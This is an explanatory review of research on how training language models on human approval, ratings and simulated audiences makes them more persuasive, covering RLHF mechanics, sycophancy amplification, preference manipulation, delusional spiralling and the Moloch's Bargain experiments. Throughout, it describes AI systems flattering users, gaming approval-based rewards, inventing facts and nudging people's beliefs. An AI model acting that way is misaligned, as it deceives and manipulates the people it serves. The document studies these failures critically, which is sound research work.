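# How language models become more persuasive when they are optimised against human responses

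## How language models learn from people's reactions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set these by training the program to predict the next fragment in a huge body of existing writing. After this training, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage relies on people. Annotators compare replies, users press a thumbs-up button, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people reacted well to. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI established the standard method with InstructGPT in 2022, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the technique with making ChatGPT's success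 possible.

Developers use people's reactions because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, even when they could not have written either. A person may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it sounds confident, flatters them or leaves out a drawback. Training towards good reactions can strengthen any of these qualities. Researchers don't yet know how much of the resulting persuasiveness comes from better argument and how much from deception, or how far laboratory results carry over to ordinary life.

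### The feedback loop

Suppose a shop that sells and repairs washing machines runs a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks whether to repair or replace her eight-year-old machine, which no longer drains. The assistant recommends cleaning the filter and, if that fails, calling an engineer. The customer then presses thumbs-up, follows a link or closes the page, and the shop's software records her reaction as a score. Once the shop has thousands of scores, its developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. They put the adjusted model on the website and use new customers' reactions to adjust it again.

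A feedback signal is any recorded reaction that developers use in this way. Developers have to repeat the loop because the model keeps changing, and reactions to an older model's replies are a poor guide to the current model's replies. Lambert reports that developers therefore try to collect feedback on the current family of models, and that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

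Developers can train a language model on reactions from real customers or from a simulated audience, in which other language models play the customers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe both methods in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They point out that developers already use both to train recommender systems, the programs that pick videos or products for a user's feed.

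### What each signal records and misses

In the standard arrangement, a company pays annotators to read two replies to the same question and mark the better one. This records only how the replies compare. An annotator may have preferred the filter advice to a sales pitch for a new machine, but both replies could be wrong. The annotator doesn't own the broken washing machine and never learns whether the advice worked. Lambert also lists preferences that appear in such data, including for long replies, certain formatting and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user where the facts do not warrant it. He puts the cost of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

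Thumbs-up ratings cost the company nothing, one reason Williams and colleagues give for the growing interest in them. Each rating comes from the person who asked the question and records whether they were pleased at that moment. The ratings leave out users who don't rate the answer, and anything that happens later or out of the user's sight. If the assistant falsely claims to have booked an engineer, the customer may well press thumbs-up before finding out.

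A click records what a user did but not why. A customer who follows a link to a new machine may have found the advice helpful, or an exaggerated warning about leaks may have frightened her. Companies can collect similar signals, such as time spent on a page or a repeated question. Lambert warns that developers may use these signals as proxies for preference without examining how they work in the setting where the model will be used.

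Retention is the share of users who come back, and companies often track it alongside conversation length. It is closely tied to revenue, because a service that people use more is usually worth more. But retention doesn't show why users return. A customer may come back next week because the first answer solved her problem or because she still needs help with it.

Researchers who study persuasion ask people directly what they think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British participants rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. They then trained models on the conversations and the measured changes of opinion. Unlike the other signals, this one measures a change of belief. It does not measure whether the new belief is more accurate, and a company cannot collect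 it without interrupting people to ask.

A model can, to some degree, raise its score on any of these signals by misleading or harming the person who reacts.

### From reactions to a changed model

Asking a person to score every reply would be slow and costly, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human feedback. Annotators compare two replies at a time, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes these comparisons as a way to handle inconsistent scores. Developers can later retrain the reward model on replies from the updated language model.

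The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a forecast of which reply an annotator will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the filter advice, reply A, scores 1.5 and the sales pitch, reply B, scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is about 0.31 if she chose A and about 1.31 if she chose B. Over thousands of pairs, the training program adjusts the reward model's weights until the average penalty is small. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both replies would not change the forecast. The scores therefore show how replies rank against each other, and no particular score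 means that a reply is true.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-k selection, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The software draws k candidate replies from the model, scores each one and sends the one with the highest score. If four candidates score 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1, the customer sees the last. If the shop switches the selection off, the old behaviour returns at once. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method with 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another. Their reward model predicted changes of belief instead of preferences. A larger k means more optimisation pressure, which is the strength with which training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring outputs.

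Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights. Developers choose example conversations and train the model to reproduce them by predicting the next fragment of text, as in its original training. The shop might use transcripts from its best salesperson. Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270 conversations that had proved highly persuasive.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on the best of its own replies. The shop collects 1,000 customer questions, has the model write 20 replies to each, and keeps the best one. Either a reward model or an audience can choose the best replies. The shop then trains the model to imitate the 1,000 chosen replies. This changes the model's weights, so it tends to write similar replies on its first attempt. Because the model never trains on the rejected replies, it gets no direct information about what to avoid.

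Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, and it uses both good and bad replies. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the fragments in high-scoring replies more probable and those in low-scoring replies less probable. The model then writes new replies with its updated weights. As this cycle repeats, replies that the starting model would hardly ever have produced can become common.

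This carries a risk, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. Lambert describes models that, after too much of this training, repeat themselves, switch languages or produce nonsense. Developers guard against it by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

training reward = reward-model score − λ × drift

Here λ sets how heavily drift counts. Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which developers estimate by comparing how probable the same reply is under the new weights and the old. If the new model writes a certain reply with probability 0.2 and the starting model with probability 0.002, the ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, which lowers a score of 2.1 to 1.64. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The penalty discourages strange replies, but it does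 much less to discourage flattery if the starting model already flatters readily, because the two probabilities are then close together.

Thumbs-up ratings do not come in pairs, so they need a slightly different training method. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which adjusts the model's weights directly from responses labelled individually as good or bad.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

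To find out whether the assistant persuades people that repairing appliances is worthwhile, researchers would randomly assign participants either to talk to it or to join a control group that does not. Everyone then rates their agreement from 0 to 100. If the average is 61 in the first group and 53 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. The change within the first group alone would be a worse measure, because people's opinions may shift just from being asked to think about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues use this definition and adjust for each participant's earlier opinion to make the estimate more precise.

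Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, illustrates an effect of about ten points with someone mildly opposed to beer who talks to the barman and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. An average effect of this size can mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

The measured effect also depends on the control group. In Hackenburg and colleagues' main comparison, the control group had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. Their figure therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and is not directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' figure. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to commit money in line with their final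 view, because people can change their rating without changing their decision. Participants usually give the second rating straight after the conversation, so researchers have to contact them again to learn whether the change lasted.

A win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges prefer one model's reply to another's. Nobody measures the judges' opinions, so a model can have a win rate of 70% without changing anybody's mind. A click rate is the share of people who click after seeing a reply. If a shop shows each customer one of two versions of its assistant at random, and the click rates are 4% and 5%, it may have good evidence that the versions affect behaviour differently, but it cannot convert the one-point difference into points on a scale of opinion.

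### Persuasion and manipulation

A persuasive effect includes both people who changed their minds on good evidence and people who believed a lie. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to cover both in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that creates false beliefs. Simon uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but his distinction is much the same.

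In the washing-machine shop, giving an accurate estimate of the repair cost is rational persuasion. Saying that only two machines remain at the sale price when the warehouse is full is deception. Saying that careful parents would not risk a flood near the nursery may persuade by exploiting fear, even if nothing in the remark is false.

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, which makes them hard to apply to a model whose training has only made some phrases more probable than others. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by how they work and their likely effects. Akbulut and colleagues keep the word "deliberately" in their definition, but in practice they count manipulative cues in the model's replies. The definition without intent is more useful for models that nobody set out to make manipulative.

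Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm to the process by which a person decides from harm to the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, but it harms the outcome only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Researchers therefore have to examine the method of influence separately from its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density, and rated the claims for accuracy. This kind of fact-checking catches the false claim about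 the warehouse but not the remark about the nursery.

### Persuasive by design or as a by-product

Persuasion post-training is training or selection whose stated aim is to make a language model more persuasive. A clear case is the use of a reward model that predicts changes in people's beliefs, where the developer knows that a higher score means a larger predicted change.

Other models become more convincing because their developers trained them for approval. The shop in the example asked only for thumbs-up ratings, but a customer more readily approves of advice that sounds certain and agrees with what she had half decided, so the training favours convincing advice whether or not it is right. Williams and colleagues trace the problem to imperfect feedback and expect it under any training method that optimises effectively for such feedback, even if the developer has no malicious intent. One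 possible precaution is to have the replies judged by someone other than the person who asked the question, since that person is the one a sycophantic reply would please. Lambert credits this idea to a question from the researcher John Schulman. A company that trains for approval may also not measure persuasion, and so would have no figure showing the change.

Theory and simulated audiences can show which behaviour a feedback signal rewards, but not how many real people would respond as the simulation assumes. Experiments with people can show that a model changed opinions or misled judges under set conditions. Tests in live products measure changes in clicks, ratings and retention, and usually leave beliefs unmeasured. A documented failure proves that a problem can reach the public without showing how common it is. Field studies are the best guide to whether persuasive skill has much effect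 where people are free to ignore the model.

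## Theory: what happens when human approval is the target

If training with a reward model and a drift penalty worked perfectly, a short formula would give the probability of every reply the finished model could write. Real training only comes close, but the formula shows which habits should spread and how fast.

### The formula for an optimised model

The formula adjusts each reply's old probability for its reward:

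new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

The old probability is the chance that the starting model writes the reply, and the reward is the reward model's score for it. The optimisation pressure, β, equals 1/λ, where λ is the weight on the drift penalty, so a smaller λ means stronger pressure. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

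Suppose a customer of the washing-machine shop has half decided to buy a new machine, although hers only needs a clean filter. The starting model praises her decision 10% of the time and gives honest advice the other 90%. The reward model always scores the flattering answer one point higher. Only the difference matters, so we can score the honest answer 0 and the flattering answer 1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the flattering answer's 0.10 by e, about 2.72, and leaves the honest answer's 0.90 unchanged. The flattering share becomes 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.90), or about 23%. At β = 3, the multiplier is about 20 and the share is 69%. At β = 10, which matches the λ of 0.1 in the earlier example of drift, the model flatters her more than 99.9% of the time.

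Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point advantage means that annotators prefer the flattering answer in only 73% of comparisons. Strong optimisation can therefore make a model give the flattering answer almost every time, even though annotators prefer the alternative in the other 27%.

Best-of-k selection has a similar effect without changing the weights. If the scorer always prefers flattery, the customer gets honest advice only when all k candidates are honest. With 12 candidates, each 90% likely to be honest, the chance of that is 0.9 to the power of 12, about 28%, so she gets flattery 72% of the time. With 20 candidates, she gets it 88% of the time. Because the software only ranks the candidates, a score lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

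In this idealised picture, both methods only reweight replies that the starting model could already write. If that model never flattered, neither method would make it start. The rarer flattery is at the start, the more optimisation it takes to make it common. With the same one-point advantage, a model that starts out flattering in 0.1% of its replies would flatter in 2% at β = 3 and in 96% at β = 10.

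### When a trait spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive from this formula the condition under which training makes a trait more common:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The trait counts as 1 when a reply has it and 0 when it does not. Cov is the covariance across the starting model's replies. It is positive when replies with the trait have a larger average exp(β × reward) than replies without it. In the shop example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.10 × 0.90 × (2.72 − 1), or about 0.155, and Z is about 1.17. Dividing the covariance by Z gives about 0.13, the rise from 10% to 23%.

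This condition also applies to features other than flattery. Suppose that 30% of the model's replies, among both the flattering and the non-flattering ones, explain what a repair would cost, and that the explanation earns half a point. At β = 3, the share of replies with an explanation rises to 66% and the share with flattery to 69%. The same training can therefore increase both sound argument and flattery.

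Under weak pressure, a trait spreads if replies that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, the few best-scoring replies matter most, so the trend can reverse. Suppose that one honest answer in twenty is so clear that it scores 3, while the other honest answers score 0 and every flattering answer scores 1. The share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 13% at β = 1 but falls to about 0.5% at β = 3, because the model then mostly gives the honest answers that score 3. If a few flattering answers were exceptionally appealing, strong pressure could instead make flattery more common. A developer who tests a model after light training may therefore see a different trend from the one that heavier training produces.

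### From annotators to the reward model

Shapira and colleagues also work out when annotators' choices would make a reward model favour sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They consider pairs of replies in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds of agreement, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing reply divided by the chance that they prefer the correction. If the reward model can reproduce the annotators' choices exactly, it scores agreement higher on average whenever the average log-odds is positive. If it can only approximate them, the proof requires the average log-odds to be large enough to outweigh the approximation error.

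A reward model can favour corrections on average even when annotators choose agreement more often. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, but the tenth is so obviously wrong that its chance is only 1%. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning is about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

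Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. They may also reward an answer that only looks correct, which later experiments with human judges measure. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, but they have not tested this. If they are right, that is a second reason to have someone other than the user judge the replies.

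To see how often reward models favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a correction. The researchers scored them with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

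They then applied best-of-k selection to replies from a different language model. A larger k produced more sycophantic answers on questions where agreement had scored higher, and fewer on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about direction, but more optimisation also improved the answers to most of the questions.

The figure of 30–40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers produced the two sets of replies by instructing the model to support the user in one and to be accurate in the other. They did not control for tone or length, so the supportive replies may have scored well because of their encouraging tone. The reward models were also small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion weights, and companies often use much larger ones.

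### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to keep sycophancy at the starting model's level:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

M_agree is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing replies, and M_correct is the same average over the corrections. In the shop example, the penalty is exactly one point, which cancels the flattering answer's advantage and keeps its share at 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one.

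To use this penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and they need to know when the user is wrong. Otherwise the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Agreement is hard to detect because people often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse it by leaving things out. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it may produce replies that exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty, but they point to a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-k selection. Nobody has yet shown how well the more careful penalty would preserve the other benefits of training.

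### Changing the person who gives the score

So far the customer's preferences have stayed the same while the model changed. A reply can also change those preferences, and the customer may then give higher scores.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in a program that recommends news. Its developers measure how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The program can improve by learning what its users like, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that a program causes in its own future data. It can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions.

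A program trained only on the next click seems to have no incentive to change its users, because the benefit would come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a small game in which one move loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Simple learners trained only on the current round almost never made the move. The researchers then ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that happened to make the move gained the later points and survived the selection. In large groups the move often became common, although the reward was unchanged. A company that compares several versions of its assistant each month and keeps the one with the best retention selects in much the same way.

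Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, assuming that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it. Selection among learners improved the predictions sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. They tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in the small game but did not work well in the simulated news service.

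Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the changing person into the mathematics. In their model, a person's score for an action depends on a state of mind, θ, which earlier actions may have altered. A system that optimises scores as they come in maximises this total:

total = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ_H, a_H)

Here a₁ is the system's first action, θ₁ is the person's state of mind at that moment, and R is the score. H is the planning horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total.

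Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. The total becomes positive at the third step, so with a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, even though he objected at the start. They also prove a more general result for a person who can change only once and cannot change back. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than any average available without it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

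Systems with short horizons can also learn harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click now but makes users trust the service less later. A system with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, which they note was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In the washing-machine shop, an assistant scored on a single thumbs-up can gain by flattering the customer, while one scored on a year of purchases can gain by slowly making her anxious about breakdowns. The second assistant may learn to do this only with susceptible customers, and such targeting has appeared in training with simulated users.

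Developers could try to avoid the problem by choosing more carefully which of a person's views count. If they count only his initial views, the system can lock him into opinions he would otherwise have outgrown. Counting only his final views ignores any objection he had before the system influenced him. Carroll and colleagues consider this second option close to standard RLHF for language models, in which people judge a reply after reading it. They compare eight rules, and each either permits harmful influence or is so restrictive that the system may have to do nothing. One rule allows influence only if every possible version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

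These examples are deliberately simple, and the researchers wrote the preferences into them. They prove that the objectives can reward manipulation, but they don't measure how easily a real system could find a way to change a real person.

### A flattering chatbot and a perfectly rational user

The example requires Bob to change his mind in one step. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a more gradual change. In delusional spiralling, long conversations with a chatbot leave someone confident of an outlandish belief. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 such cases documented by the Human Line Project, and ask whether delusional spiralling could happen to a user who makes no errors of reasoning.

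The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are. She starts at 50% and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In each round, she states an opinion at random, weighted by her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. The share of sycophantic replies is π.

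A user who believes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%) for each piece of evidence. Twelve more pieces on one side than on the other take her from 50% to over 99%. If she voices a doubt early on, a sycophantic chatbot, which only picks replies that agree with her in the current round, confirms it. The doubt grows, so she is more likely to voice it again, and the next reply strengthens it further.

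Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero.

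In another version, the chatbot could not state anything false. It could still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report, so it could leave out the one that contradicted the user, and fact-checking would not detect the omission. This version misled users less often than the original, but still more often than an impartial chatbot did.

Telling the user about sycophancy also helped, but only partly. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies but not how often it does so (π), so she has to work out both π and the safety of vaccines from the same replies. When a reply agrees with her, the chatbot may be flattering her or she may be right. If π is very high, the chatbot agrees so regularly that she notices and stops relying on it. At moderate values, the chatbot still gives her some useful evidence, so she would be wrong to ignore it altogether, but in some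 conversations a run of flattering replies happens to look like honest evidence and misleads her. She was misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%, and the rate declined once π reached about 60%.

The informed user had more trouble with the truthful chatbot than with the one that made things up. When both pieces of evidence contradict her, a truthful chatbot has to disagree with her, which makes it look more impartial than it is. Chandra and colleagues compare the result to a finding in economics that a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

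The increase is small for informed users. Averaged over the possible chatbots, someone who reasons perfectly and has a correct picture of those chatbots will be wrong at most 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues argue that a small increase still matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

They also describe their ideally rational user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. This goes too far, because a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would be safer, although she would also learn less. And their user has no other source of information, whereas most people can ask a doctor or a friend. The model shows that delusional spiralling need not involve careless thinking, but it cannot show how often sycophancy caused the documented cases.

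### How far the theory reaches

All these results assume something about what people reward. The formula gives the direction of change for known rewards, but it does not show how strongly real feedback favours agreement, let alone deceit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found a preference for agreement in a minority of its questions. In three collections of human choices between model replies, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the preferred replies are somewhat more validating on average. But ties are common, the difference varies in size between collections, and the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. If a customer is right that her filter is blocked, a preference for the reply that agrees with her does no harm.

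Small advantages in reward can still matter, because the formula multiplies the reward by the pressure. If flattery has an advantage of 0.1 points, annotators prefer it in only 52.5% of comparisons. At β = 10, that advantage has the same effect as a one-point advantage at β = 1, and raises flattery from 10% to 23%. If the advantage exists only in some kinds of conversation, an average over all conversations may hide it, and training could increase flattery in those conversations while reducing it elsewhere.

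Approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also revise their answers towards sources other than the user. When the user and an outside source support different wrong answers, models side with the outside source more often. The paper argues that models generally draw on information in the conversation, and that factual sycophancy is probably what happens when they give the user's view too much weight. If so, more careful annotators would solve only part of the problem. Another possible explanation, from *Epistemic Traps* (2026), is that the model cannot represent honesty and agreement as separate qualities and treats them as a trade-off on a single scale.

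The same formula makes honest answers more common when they score best. If the honest answer in the shop had the one-point advantage, flattery would fall from 10% to 4% at β = 1 and to below 1% at β = 3. Developers can most easily make honest answers score best when a program can check them, as with a mathematical proof or code that has to pass a test. The shop could get closer to such a check by asking the customer a week later whether her machine drains.

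## Simulated audiences: training to win customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a simulated audience to study what a model learns when it competes for customers, votes and likes. The title is their name for a trade-off in which a model becomes more competitive but less honest and safe. They report that training produced this trade-off in all three settings, but the results in their tables are more mixed than the abstract suggests.

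### Two replies and twenty judges

El and Zou trained two small open models with about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model read a real Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a campaign statement, and in the social-media task it turned a news article into a post. The instructions told the model to make the text appealing but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

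For each training source, the model wrote two replies, reasoning in writing before each one. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty simulated people, each based on a short biography, who read both replies, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The two biographies that El and Zou print describe film characters: Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou's simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the reply that most of the audience chose and the reasoning behind it. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this text.

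Their other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's written comments:

text-feedback loss = penalty for the winning reply + penalties for the 20 comments

Each penalty is again the negative logarithm of a probability. Unlike a choice, a comment may show which detail of a pitch was decisive.

### How much the models gained

El and Zou next used the same simulated audience to compare each trained model with its untrained version on the test sources. The table gives the trained model's win rate in percentage points above 50%, which would be a tie.

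| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.08 | 0.52 | 6.26 | 5.93 |
| Elections | 2.41 | 3.04 | 4.16 | 4.87 |
| Social media | 5.44 | 7.51 | 2.82 | 2.43 |

In the largest sales result, the trained model's pitch won 56.26% of the comparisons, which the abstract describes as a 6.3% increase in sales. But total sales could not rise, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products. The figure only shows how customers divided between the two pitches.

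### How often the replies were harmful

El and Zou measured harm by having a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each test reply. The next table gives the percentage of replies it flagged, averaged over three rounds of grading.

| Behaviour | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
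| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

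Most of the rates rose. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social-media posts, where text feedback nearly tripled disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. All three rounds of grading gave almost the same result. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular with the audience.

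The labels in the table are broader than the questions GPT-4o answered to assign them. For disinformation, GPT-4o judged whether the reply introduced any number missing from the source, which would count a correctly calculated total but miss a false claim without figures. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use without saying anything false. El and Zou checked 20 examples of each behaviour by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though least often on unsafe encouragement. Twenty examples are too few to detect an error rate of one or two per cent, which is as large as some of the rates in the table.

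### The figures in the abstract

The abstract pairs each gain with a harm, but two of its three pairs combine results from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning alone, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while both harms come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's own figures were 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, so combining the two models' results makes the rise in disinformation look smaller and the rise in populism look larger. The social-media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

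A bigger problem is that the abstract gives gains in percentage points but harms as percentage changes from a low starting rate. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. Even that small increase is doubtful, because it comes entirely from the first of GPT-4o's three rounds of grading. In that round, GPT-4o flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two rounds, it flagged 26 from each model.

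### Whether dishonesty won the contests

If the trained models won more often by deceiving the audience, deception should have increased enough to account for the extra wins. If a flagged reply always beat an unflagged one and all other contests were even, the trained model would gain half the difference between its flag rate and its opponent's. That would account for 0.16 of the 5.93 points Llama gained in sales pitches with text feedback, and about 1.6 of the 7.51 points Qwen gained in social-media posts. Populist language could explain more, up to about half of Qwen's gain in elections with text feedback.

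Most of the improvement in sales and on social media therefore came from something that GPT-4o did not flag, which may have been clearer writing, a livelier tone, or exaggeration too vague to count as false. In El and Zou's example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it mentioned silicone, which is not in the product description. GPT-4o might flag the invented silicone, but it is probably less likely to flag "high-quality", which is a common claim in advertising.

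Qwen's sales results also fit poorly with the idea that success required deception. After rejection fine-tuning, its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate barely changed. El and Zou report a strong correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case includes only three versions of one model, the untrained one and one from each of the two training methods.

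Selection cannot fully explain the rise in Qwen's invented numbers either. If a model perfectly imitates whichever of two replies the audience prefers, a rare habit can at most double, even if the audience always prefers it. Qwen's rate started at 1.66%, so selection could have raised it to about 3.3%, but it reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. Qwen may have learned a more general style, such as including more figures, and got some of them wrong. A developer who looked only for lies among the winning examples would miss that kind of problem.

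### A different audience, and some real people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but harm increased less consistently. With the original biographies, 18 of the 20 harm rates were higher after training, compared with 13 with the demographic profiles. Populism and misrepresentation still rose for both models under both methods. Disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The size of the change in harm, and sometimes its direction, therefore depends on how the researcher describes the audience.

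They also tested one trained model on people. Participants saw 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch from the untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

This is good evidence that the improvement in sales pitches was not specific to GPT-4o-mini. The close match is partly luck, because a sample of this size is compatible with anything from about 53% to 59%. The true range is somewhat wider, because El and Zou treated the choices as independent even though they came from only 38 people.
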